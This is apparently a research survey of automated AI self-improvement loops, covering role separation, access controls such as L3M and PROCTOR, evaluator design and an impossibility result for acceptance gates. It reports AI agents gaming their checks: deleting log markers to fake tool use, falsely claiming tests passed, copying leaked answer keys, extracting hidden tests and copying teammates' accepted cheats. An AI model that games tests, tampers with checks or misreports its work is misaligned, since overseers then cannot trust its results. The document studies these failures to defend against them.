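An agent first writes a short paper describing its proposed method. One Opus 4.8 monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another checks that the code matches the paper. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submits the resulting weights. If the agent edits the code after approval, the evaluator does not score the method until the monitors approve it again.

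The evaluator is a separate process that runs three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark b, it calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so a method that does not improve the model on every benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly reduce performance in general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

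The leaderboard identifies the leading methods, and results on the hidden benchmark determine which one is selected. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then test that method in two ways that played no part in the selection. They apply it to larger models, and they run Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents difficult situations and a judge scores how the target behaves over several turns.

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers took the top method regardless of its hidden score, so they did not select on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better than the untrained model in nearly all the Petri audits. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalise.

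The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers made proposals. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The design of the comparison heavily favours the agents, however. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is probably inflated by luck.

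The check on general abilities is also weak. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them. The evaluator still accepted these methods because its samples were large enough to rule out a collapse in ability but too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

A later scan of the agents' work found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which became a reported result. Opus 4.8 also did this scan, so it may have missed tricks that a model like itself would accept. The Petri audits used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both to create the situations and to judge the answers. This partly separates the audits from the proposer, although both models come from Anthropic.

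In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Petri had been a validator in the main study, but here it was the evaluator that guided the search. The best result scored 65% on the Petri audit, a score that the search directly optimized. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### How the four designs compare

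| System | Proposer | What the proposer sees | Evaluator | Selector | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Earlier programs and their scores | The user's scoring function, sometimes with model grades | Program database with fixed rules | Not built in; engineers add one for some uses |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent under improvement | Logs of its own benchmark runs | Fixed coding benchmarks | Archive with fixed rules | None in the loop; transfer tests afterwards |
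| AI co-scientist | Gemini 2.0 agents | Literature, reviews and tournament feedback | Other Gemini 2.0 agents | Tournament, then a scientist | Laboratory tests of a few candidates |
| Automated alignment researchers | Claude Opus 4.8 agents | Total and per-benchmark scores, other agents' code | Separate process running safety benchmarks | Leaderboard, then a hidden benchmark | Petri audits and larger models |

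The roles are most clearly separated when the evaluator is a program that runs the candidate. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers can keep the scoring code outside the files that the proposer may edit. In the co-scientist, the proposer and the evaluator are the same model with different prompts, which is easy to build but does little to stop them making the same mistakes. The alignment study combines the two approaches. A separate process calculates the scores, but Opus 4.8 checks the code written by other copies of Opus 4.8, because judging whether a training method breaks the rules requires understanding the method.

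The validator is the role most often missing. Only the alignment study checks every selected method with a test that was not used to guide the search or choose the winner. Time and money are probably a large part of the reason. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues used subsets of the benchmarks because full evaluations were too expensive. The alignment researchers worked mostly with small models that trained in half an hour, which left more of the budget for a separate test.

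## What kind of independence does each role need?

Two roles in an improvement loop can be independent in authority, information, data or error, and they can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

Independence of authority concerns what each role may write, run or apply. For example, the agent that patches the sorting library can't edit the benchmark or merge its own work. Independence of information concerns which tasks, labels and scores each role sees. The same agent never sees the 500 hidden tests.

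Independence of data concerns which tasks the loop uses for each decision. Suppose the team has 30 patches and merges the one that does best on the hidden tests. The agent still hasn't seen those tests, but the winner's result is partly luck, so the team needs other tests to find out how good the patch is.

Independence of error means that two roles do not tend to fail on the same cases. Let E be the event that the evaluator accepts a given bad patch, and V the event that the validator accepts it. Their errors are independent if P(V | E) = P(V). If each role accepts 10% of bad patches, the share that gets past both is 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they always fail together.

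File permissions can keep roles independent in authority and information, and a fixed split of the tasks can keep their data independent. No comparable measure ensures that their errors are independent. A designer can give the second role a different model or method, but can only tell whether that helped by comparing the two roles' mistakes on the same cases.

### What each role needs

The validator needs all four kinds of independence. Without independence of authority and information, it becomes a second evaluator. If the loop already used the same tasks to choose the candidate, the check only repeats an earlier measurement. If the validator makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, it approves whatever the evaluator wrongly approved.

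The evaluator must have independence of authority, so that nothing the proposer writes can change how scoring works. It can't have much independence of information or data, because it reuses the same tasks every round and sends its scores back to the proposer. Independence of error helps, but a loop can do without it if a good validator follows. Such a loop will waste rounds, however, and may never get a good candidate to the validator.

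A selector that is a fixed rule also needs only independence of authority. The sorting library's merge rule can work without access to the tests, and it makes no judgments that could share an error with another role. A model acting as selector does make such judgments, so it needs independence of error too.

The proposer needs neither independent data nor independent errors. It may be wrong most of the time, and it can tune its patches on every task it has access to, as long as it cannot tamper with its own score or see the validator's tasks.

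Applying a change is a separate permission from choosing it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a round as three operations: an updater generates candidates, a selection step picks one under the evaluator's guidance, and another function commits it to the system. For the sorting library, with a validator that also times patches on fresh arrays, the permissions could look like this:

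| Permission | Proposer | Evaluator | Validator | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the library's source | In a working copy | No | No | No |
| Read the 40 benchmark arrays | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read the hidden tests and fresh arrays | No | No | Yes | No |
| Run the patched library | On its own arrays | On the 40 arrays | On the hidden tests and fresh arrays | No |
| See the benchmark time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
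| See the validator's result | Only the merge decision | No | In full | Pass or fail, and the time |
| Merge a patch | No | No | No | When the patch meets the rule |
| Edit the benchmark, the hidden tests or the rule | No | No | No | No |

The permissions in the last row stay with the team, who make such changes between runs.

Permission to run code is easy to get wrong. The benchmark has to pass all 40 arrays to the patched library to time it, so a patch could save copies to a file for the agent to read later. To prevent this, the evaluator has to run the library in an environment where nothing the library writes remains after the run.

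### How PROCTOR divides authority

Wahi's field report describes PROCTOR, a system that applies similar limits to loops that rewrite prompts. Most of the prompts instruct agents that review contracts or check them for compliance. The report draws on several months of running such loops on ten test suites in 2026.

A single agent, the Orchestrator, holds all the tools. It runs the tests, reads and writes files, splits the tasks and applies approved patches. Three other models receive text and return text, with no access to files:

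- The Critic reads the current prompt and the training cases that failed, and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest wording, so that it can't invent a diagnosis to justify an edit.
- The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a patch. It never sees the test program and can't apply its own work.
- The Auditor, which Wahi also calls the Teacher, reads the patch and judges whether it will generalise, fits the prompt's structure, stays concise and gives instructions that the agent can follow. It does not judge whether the patch works, because the Orchestrator measures that.

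The Critic and the Optimizer together form the proposer. The Auditor is an evaluator despite its name, because its objections go back to the Optimizer, which can revise a patch up to three times. The Orchestrator runs the main evaluation and acts as the selector. The three text-only models start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones, so all the information that carries over is in the prompt and a scorecard, both of which people can read.

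The acceptance rule has two stages. Let S be the current prompt, p a patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Auditor approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it after running the tests again only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The mechanical checks reject a patch that adds more than one example or makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the Critic has asked for a restructuring). They also reject a patch that tells the agent to read files, search or run commands, or that changes the declared format of the agent's output. Both M and T must be 1, so a patch that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the Auditor approves it.

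PROCTOR does not use its held-out tasks to decide whether to keep a patch. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, PROCTOR records a warning for the people who run it but still keeps the patch. It also keeps patches that leave the training score unchanged.

Wahi relies on mechanical checks for the final decision, partly because changing a model judge's instructions failed to improve its ratings of code. Over four rounds of changes, the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings stayed between 43% and 46%, having started at 46%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 52%. Wahi concludes that removing an option works better than asking a model to behave differently. The evidence for this is thin, because the improved judge matched the reference ratings on only three more of the 54 code directories than the original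 judge did, and each figure comes from a single run.

### The failures behind the safeguards

Several of PROCTOR's safeguards answer failures that Wahi saw in earlier or less protected loops.

An early prototype tuned the same kind of judge, which rates code from 1 to 5, to match human experts' ratings more closely. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the test program silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The human ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selector promoted the broken prompt, and a person found the fault afterwards.

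This was a failure of authority, because a candidate could set its own ratings to 3 by returning nothing readable. PROCTOR now rejects a patch if the prompt declares a different output format or no longer parses. Counting a missing rating as an error would also have removed the reward for unreadable output, and *Veritas* counts missing verdicts as errors in its main measure of agreement.

The cached answer keys mentioned earlier were a failure of informational independence. The agents had file tools and copied the expected answers from earlier test results in their folders. The 100% score came from a suite of 47 contract cases, and it fell to 68.1% after Wahi removed the tools and the files. On five other suites, the agents also scored 100% with the leak, but 35.3% to 88.9% without it.

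A mistake in the test suite exposed the cheating. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal legal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the cheating agents gave it. Wahi now plants one such case, called a canary, in a suite, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. A canary can reveal a leak by any route, even one that nobody thought to block. It fails if an agent copies other answers but deliberately gets the canary wrong, which Wahi has not observed.

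Removing the file tools caused four cases to time out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file first. Adding a note at the end of the section to skip this step fixed two of them. Moving the note to the top and giving it explicit priority fixed all four.

The frozen held-out tasks guard against overfitting to the training cases. Wahi had seen this problem in the code-rating judge, whose prompt reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning but 51.9% on all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. PROCTOR runs the whole suite once, splits it into training and held-out parts with the same share of passes and failures, and never changes the split. The Critic, Optimizer and Auditor see no held-out cases. The Orchestrator sees only the held-out pass rate, not which cases failed. But it reads that rate after every iteration, and repeated use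 gradually makes a held-out set less reliable as a check on overfitting.

Held-out tasks graded by the same model judge would not have caught the keyword padding, because the padding would have raised those scores too. In the compliance suites, the judge compared the agent's reasons with a human reviewer's and favoured certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with stock phrases full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more accurately.

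PROCTOR's Auditor looks for stretches of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and checks whether a new rule would still hold on unseen cases. These checks target memorised cases, so they may miss phrasing that raises the judge's score on every case. Catching that phrasing requires independence of error, which means a measurement that doesn't share the judge's bias toward keywords. The compliance suites provide one by separately comparing the agent's decision on each clause with the human reviewer's. If explanation scores rise sharply but agreement with the reviewer doesn't, there is reason to suspect the judge.

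The inverted label is harder to catch because every role relied on it. A program that turned human feedback into reference labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One mislabelled agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked this as a mistake, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt to raise the score.

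PROCTOR's acceptance rule would favour that patch, because agreeing with the wrong label raises the pass rate. The patch would also score better on held-out cases labelled by the same faulty program. The check has to come from outside the loop, for example from a person who compares a sample of the labels with the reviewers' original comments.

### How strong is the evidence for PROCTOR?

Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 iterations:

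| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

Wahi describes each one as a bad promotion that the checks prevented, but this doesn't fit all 13. The placeholder entry refers to the deleted rubric, which the prototype did promote and only a person caught. The two patches with too many examples may have been harmless, because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the separately written mechanical check allowed one.

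The six reversals are the best evidence in the log. In each case, the patch passed the mechanical checks and the Auditor approved it, but the pass rate then fell, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. These cases show that running the tests catches failures that a model reading the patch does not, which is why the Auditor should not have the final decision.

The log can't show how many bad patches got through, and Wahi reports no comparison with the same loop without the safeguards. The ten suites contain between 9 and 100 cases each. PROCTOR sets cases aside only when a suite has at least 20, so seven of the suites have no held-out cases. On the largest suite, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the gain was real, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and the result on an unchanged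 suite could move by one case between runs.

All of this comes from one author's account of a system that others can't inspect, because it runs on private infrastructure. Every agent and judge belongs to one model family, so the separate roles may share many of their errors. Senior engineers supplied the reference code ratings for only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match them supplied the rest.

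Wahi also lists three kinds of failure that have no mechanical solution. In one, the judge gets the severity of faults wrong. For example, an agent correctly reported an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting a stray semicolon. In another, the judge rejects a correct explanation because it differs from the reference. The Auditor also has weaknesses, since the Optimizer learns from each objection and may end up writing patches to satisfy it. The scan for forbidden instructions catches only listed wordings.

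Wahi argues that no faulty component can complete a bad change alone. This is convincing for the three text-only models but less so for the Orchestrator, which runs the tests, applies the patches and keeps the scorecard. The other models have no tools to check its work.

In the one run for which Wahi gives full figures, the extra roles (Critic, Optimizer and Auditor) used only about 15,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, compared with about 45 million for running the 100 test cases. No safeguard rejected anything in that run.

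### Separation through code layout

*Veritas* enforces independence of information through the structure of its code. The system writes verifiers, which are programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. The model that writes a verifier receives the task and the starting state of its environment, but not a reference solution, the official tests, the correct labels or any attempt at the task.

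The code that generates verifiers and the code that scores them don't import each other. The generating code contains no reference to labels or candidate solutions, while the scoring code loads the labels and treats the generator as a black box. A programmer therefore can't pass a label to the model by accident, because that would require writing a new connection between the two, which would be visible in the code.

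The designers also tell the model which evidence a verifier should trust. An agent can claim to have cancelled a booking when it hasn't, so the verifier must rely on the database rather than the agent's claim whenever the database can show what happened.

A separate loop improved the instructions for writing verifiers. The model that proposed edits received only total counts of each kind of failure, and a mechanical check rejected any edit that named a task or touched a file outside an approved list. The loop kept four edits in 32 rounds. Only two applied to the benchmarks in the main results, and both came from the first 11 rounds, when the acceptance rule included no significance test. In the last seven rounds, the rule required a statistically significant gain and a confirming run, and no edit passed. The early edits may have benefited from luck, or the loop may have found the easy improvements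 first.

In the main results, independence of data is weaker than independence of information. Those results use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the official verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the system scored 0.79 and the best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73. But the designers had developed the system on those same tasks and kept the real test tasks in reserve.

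Two benchmarks that the designers added after finalizing the method provide a fairer test. The system still beat the best alternatives, scoring 0.47 against 0.39 on one and 0.55 against 0.47 on the other. However, the verifiers were much less reliable on these benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *Veritas* has not yet tested its verifiers inside an improvement loop, where rejecting so many correct candidates could stall the search.

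Code layout can't remove what a model already knows, and the model may have seen these public benchmarks during training. Code layout also doesn't protect a test program that a candidate can reach while it runs. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any task. The exploit worked because the official tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

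### Separation through access grants

L3M controls what an agent can reach while it runs (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). Amazon researchers wrote the system in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. For each permission in the grant, L3M creates a token that no other code can forge. Any operation on files, processes or the network requires the matching token, so an agent without a network token cannot make a network request.

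A parent agent can create child agents, but a child's grant at creation can't exceed its parent's, and no agent can add to its own grant. Eisenach and colleagues proved these properties for the checks the program runs. A malicious web page could lead the model to request anything, but the model could still do only what its grant allows.

L3M also separates writing code from approving and running it. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build instructions, but only a person can approve it. The approval applies to a hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. If the agent changes one character, the hash no longer matches, and L3M refuses to run the file until a person approves it again. An acceptance rule could use the same method to ensure the selector merges exactly the patch the validator tested.

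Proofs do not remove the need for a separate evaluator. If an agent is improving L3M itself, a change that breaks a proved property won't compile, but the agent could make it compile by weakening the statement of the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend holding the specification and the evaluation criteria under a different grant from the optimizer's. They present this as a design and report no measured gain from an improvement loop.

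Grants can also limit how much information passes between agents. In one example, a private agent can read secret source code but has no network access, while a second agent can search the web but can't read the code. They communicate only by messages. Let S be the source code, M the messages from the private agent and E everything the second agent sends out. If the messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, then

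I(S; E) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ 8k bits,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, given what is already public. The bound fails if the agents have another channel, such as the timing of messages, and L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

The same reasoning applies to PROCTOR's held-out tasks. A pass rate on 19 cases can take 20 values, so each reading reveals at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A list of which cases failed could reveal up to 19 bits, and the text of the failures could reveal far more.

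L3M can enforce only the grants that people write. Someone could give one agent access to both the secret code and the network, and the system would allow it. The proofs don't cover an agent that is allowed to use an unrestricted command line, and no theorem covers a whole session.

Restricting tools also reduces what an agent can achieve. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks. With a command line and no review, its success rate over three attempts at each task was 41.7%. Without the command line, when every remaining tool was either reversible or limited in advance, the rate fell to 27.0%. Having a second model review each command left the success rate roughly unchanged but required about 85% more model calls. PROCTOR's Optimizer can work without tools because it only edits text. A proposer that writes software usually has to run it, so it needs a place to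 do so that is separate from the evaluator's files.

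## How can a proposer score well without improving anything?

A proposer can raise its score without improving the system in three ways. It can alter the measurement, for example with a sorting patch that slows the benchmark's clock. It can read information that the designers meant to hide, such as the answers to the hidden tests. Or it can pass an intact test without doing what the designers intended, as the patch that stored sorted copies of the 40 benchmark arrays did. Access controls can block the first two, but not the patch with the stored copies, because it needs no forbidden access.

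### Altering the measurement

An agent evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by disabling the check on its own behaviour. It came from a side experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave their system the goal of eliminating false reports of tool use. They had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given very long inputs, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

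To detect false reports of tool use, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text and expose the false report. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false reports and, once it had none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

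Over 150 rounds, one agent reached the maximum average score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second modification removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could invent tool results without triggering the check. The next best agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried methods such as deleting invented results from the output. Other things being equal, the rule for choosing parents would favour the agent that cheated.

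Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code did not prevent it, because the check relied on a log written by code that the agent could edit. The agent could not have edited a log kept by a separate program that runs the tools. The scoring rule also counted missing evidence in the candidate's favour, as PROCTOR's prototype did when it filled in a 3 for every missing rating.

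### Reading hidden information

PROCTOR's agents found leaked answers in their own folders, but a model may also extract information from a test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

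METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating:

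| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The two lower figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, since an undetected cheat counts as a success.

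METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

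This was a single evaluation, but an improvement loop could face the same problem every round. If its selector uses only the pass rate, it counts every cheat as a success. Penalising the cheating that monitors detect may favour candidates that hide their cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so overt, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

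### Satisfying the letter of an intact test

In the robotics study mentioned earlier, *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), the agent exploited an evaluator's mistake without tampering with anything or reading anything secret. Coding agents spent 123 rounds improving the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The target task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. A program judged each step using the simulator's exact record of where everything was.

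For one of these steps, the robot had to drive close enough to reach its target. The evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The agent's code ended up stopping the robot at this limit, and 276 recorded successes were at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The robot then failed to grasp the object, because the region an arm can reach is not a simple sphere.

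Wang does not consider this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent did what the evaluator required. The robot's description was also wrong because it omitted the torso lift, which would have made the top shelf reachable. The agents reported 34 times that they lacked information about the robot's moving parts.

The loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 attempts. The faulty distance test explains only part of this. Wang's log records a new reach evaluator after round 37, and the robot still failed in every later round. In the last 21 rounds, the robot always failed in three of the four fridge scenes because it could not identify the top shelf. The agent had tried to define "top shelf" through geometric rules, and the code grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. Over 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures, the agent fixed one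 every time and never fixed the other. Such code can pass a test on the recorded scene without a general method for finding a top shelf.

Even a real improvement to one step may barely affect the whole task. Let pⱼ be the chance that step j succeeds once the robot has reached it, and πⱼ the chance of reaching it. If a change raises pⱼ by Δpⱼ, the chance of completing the task rises by

ΔS = πⱼ × Δpⱼ × (the product of pᵢ for all later steps i).

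From round 66 onward, only 2.7% of fridge attempts passed the first four steps. Making the fifth step 20 percentage points more reliable would therefore raise the success rate by at most about 0.5 points, even if no later step failed. In round 118, the loop accepted a grasping method that had won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes. The robot then failed all 60 of its next attempts across three tasks.

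The study covered one run in one simulated kitchen, and people repaired the evaluators, tests and other supporting code 113 times during it, so it can't show how much each fault contributed. It does show why the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of progress.

### How an accepted shortcut spreads

A proposer can pick up a shortcut from the record of earlier candidates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

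Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents working in teams that could read one another's submissions, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In a separate experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting the cheat from the start did not stop agents from copying it either. A model reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

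The proposer in these experiments may have treated an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, or it may have learned from the cheat itself how to pass the test. The second possibility is a concern for loops such as the one in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, which give the proposer a record of discarded changes as well as accepted ones, because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying. The rates may be lower in ordinary loops, where honest work can usually pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

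### Can an automatic acceptance rule be perfect?

Better engineering could have prevented each of the failures above. But Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in the most general setting, no automatic gate can be free of mistakes.

They treat every version of an agent as a program. The true score J(p) of program p is 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise the score is 0. A candidate q improves on the incumbent p if J(q) > J(p). The gate V is a program that receives the code of both and always finishes with a decision, where V(p, q) = 1 means accept and V(p, q) = 0 means reject. An ideal gate would have two properties:

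- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate accepts only improvements.
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate accepts every improvement.

Suppose a gate has both. Take an incumbent p that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now write a candidate q that runs the gate on p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The gate always finishes, so q does too.

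If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The candidate is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound.

If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has then rejected a candidate that is better than the incumbent, so it is not complete.

One of these must happen, so no gate can have both properties for every pair of programs. In the sorting library, q would correspond to a patch that runs the merge rule on its own code and sorts slowly if the rule accepts it.

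The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues also consider several ways around it:

- The gate could have an easier job. Instead of judging every candidate, it would only have to find one improvement in the proposer's list whenever the list contains one. A proposer can defeat this by listing a candidate that does the opposite of what the search result calls for.
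- The gate could make random choices and be wrong at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could work through all the possible random choices and take the more likely decision. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out.
- The designers could hide the gate's code. This makes the harmful candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

### What a time limit restores and what it misses

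The proof depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Real loops set time limits, and Moser and colleagues show that a perfect gate is then possible, but only for a more limited score. Let J_T(p) be 1 if program p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate takes a fixed number of candidates, each generated within a time limit, runs each for up to T steps, and returns the first whose score beats the incumbent's. This procedure always finishes, returns only candidates that raise J_T, and finds one if there is one among those candidates.

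The self-referential candidate no longer causes a contradiction. It has to run the gate before it can answer, but the gate runs trials of up to T steps and takes more than T steps in total. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

However, a perfect gate for the time-limited score can still make the system worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates for a benchmark with 2k tasks, where k is any whole number. Version i of the program solves i tasks within the time limit, solves 2k − 2i tasks correctly but too late, and gets the remaining i wrong. With six tasks, the scores are:

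| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Wrong | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The measured score rises each time, so the gate accepts all three updates, even though the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of these programs refers to the gate, and the proposer need not be trying to cheat. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. The example proves that this kind of decline is possible, but not that it is common.

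### How much does the theorem matter in practice?

For gates that judge one candidate at a time, the theorem adds little to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. Rice showed that no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs' behaviour has it and others' lacks it. Being better than a fixed incumbent is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the extension to search, and the conditions under which a perfect gate is possible.

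The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that every gate fails on at least one candidate, but that candidate may never appear in a real loop. None of the failures described earlier needed a candidate that depended on the gate's decision.

Moser and colleagues argue that a proposer could learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from a reviewer's comments, and then write candidates that depend on the prediction. This is plausible, since most loops give the proposer such feedback. But whenever the prediction is wrong, the gate accepts a good candidate or rejects a bad one, as the designers want. Real loops also limit running time and the number of candidates, so the example of the declining true score is probably more relevant to them than the impossibility proof. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that uses a person's judgment.

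A gate can also be sound if its designers give up completeness. A gate that rejects every candidate is sound but useless. A more practical gate, like the one in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof that it is better. Moser and colleagues show that, for the score in their theorem, such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. This is often acceptable in an improvement loop, because a false acceptance usually does more harm than a missed improvement.

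Strict tests can still reject many potentially useful changes. In Wang's loop, 119 of the rejected candidates had fixed at least one recorded failure. One test required a candidate to fix at least 60% of the recorded cases of a problem, but most problems had only one or two recorded cases. A candidate that fixed one of two cases therefore failed, and never reached the test on new scenes that could have shown whether it worked more generally. Wang later changed the rule to let such partial fixes through to that test.

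A sound gate also guarantees only the property it checks. The patch that stores sorted copies of the 40 benchmark arrays could have a valid proof that it sorts those arrays faster.

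## How does repeated selection turn measurement noise into apparent progress?

A loop can appear to make steady progress even if nobody has tampered with the evaluator and none of the accepted changes helps. Every score contains some luck, because a test uses a limited number of tasks and a system may perform differently from one run to the next. Keeping the highest of many scores favours lucky candidates, so the winner's score is too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

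### A loop in which no proposal helps

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how much progress a loop would report if every proposal were exactly as good as the starting system. The loop scores the starting system and then N proposals, and accepts any proposal that scores higher than the incumbent. In their formula r(c) = u(c) + e(c), the true quality u is the same for every candidate in this case, so scores differ only in the error e. The errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, so ties don't occur.

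The incumbent always holds the highest score so far, which means that a proposal must beat every earlier score to replace it. Count the starting system's score as the first. The i-th score is equally likely to take any place among the first i, so it is the highest with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

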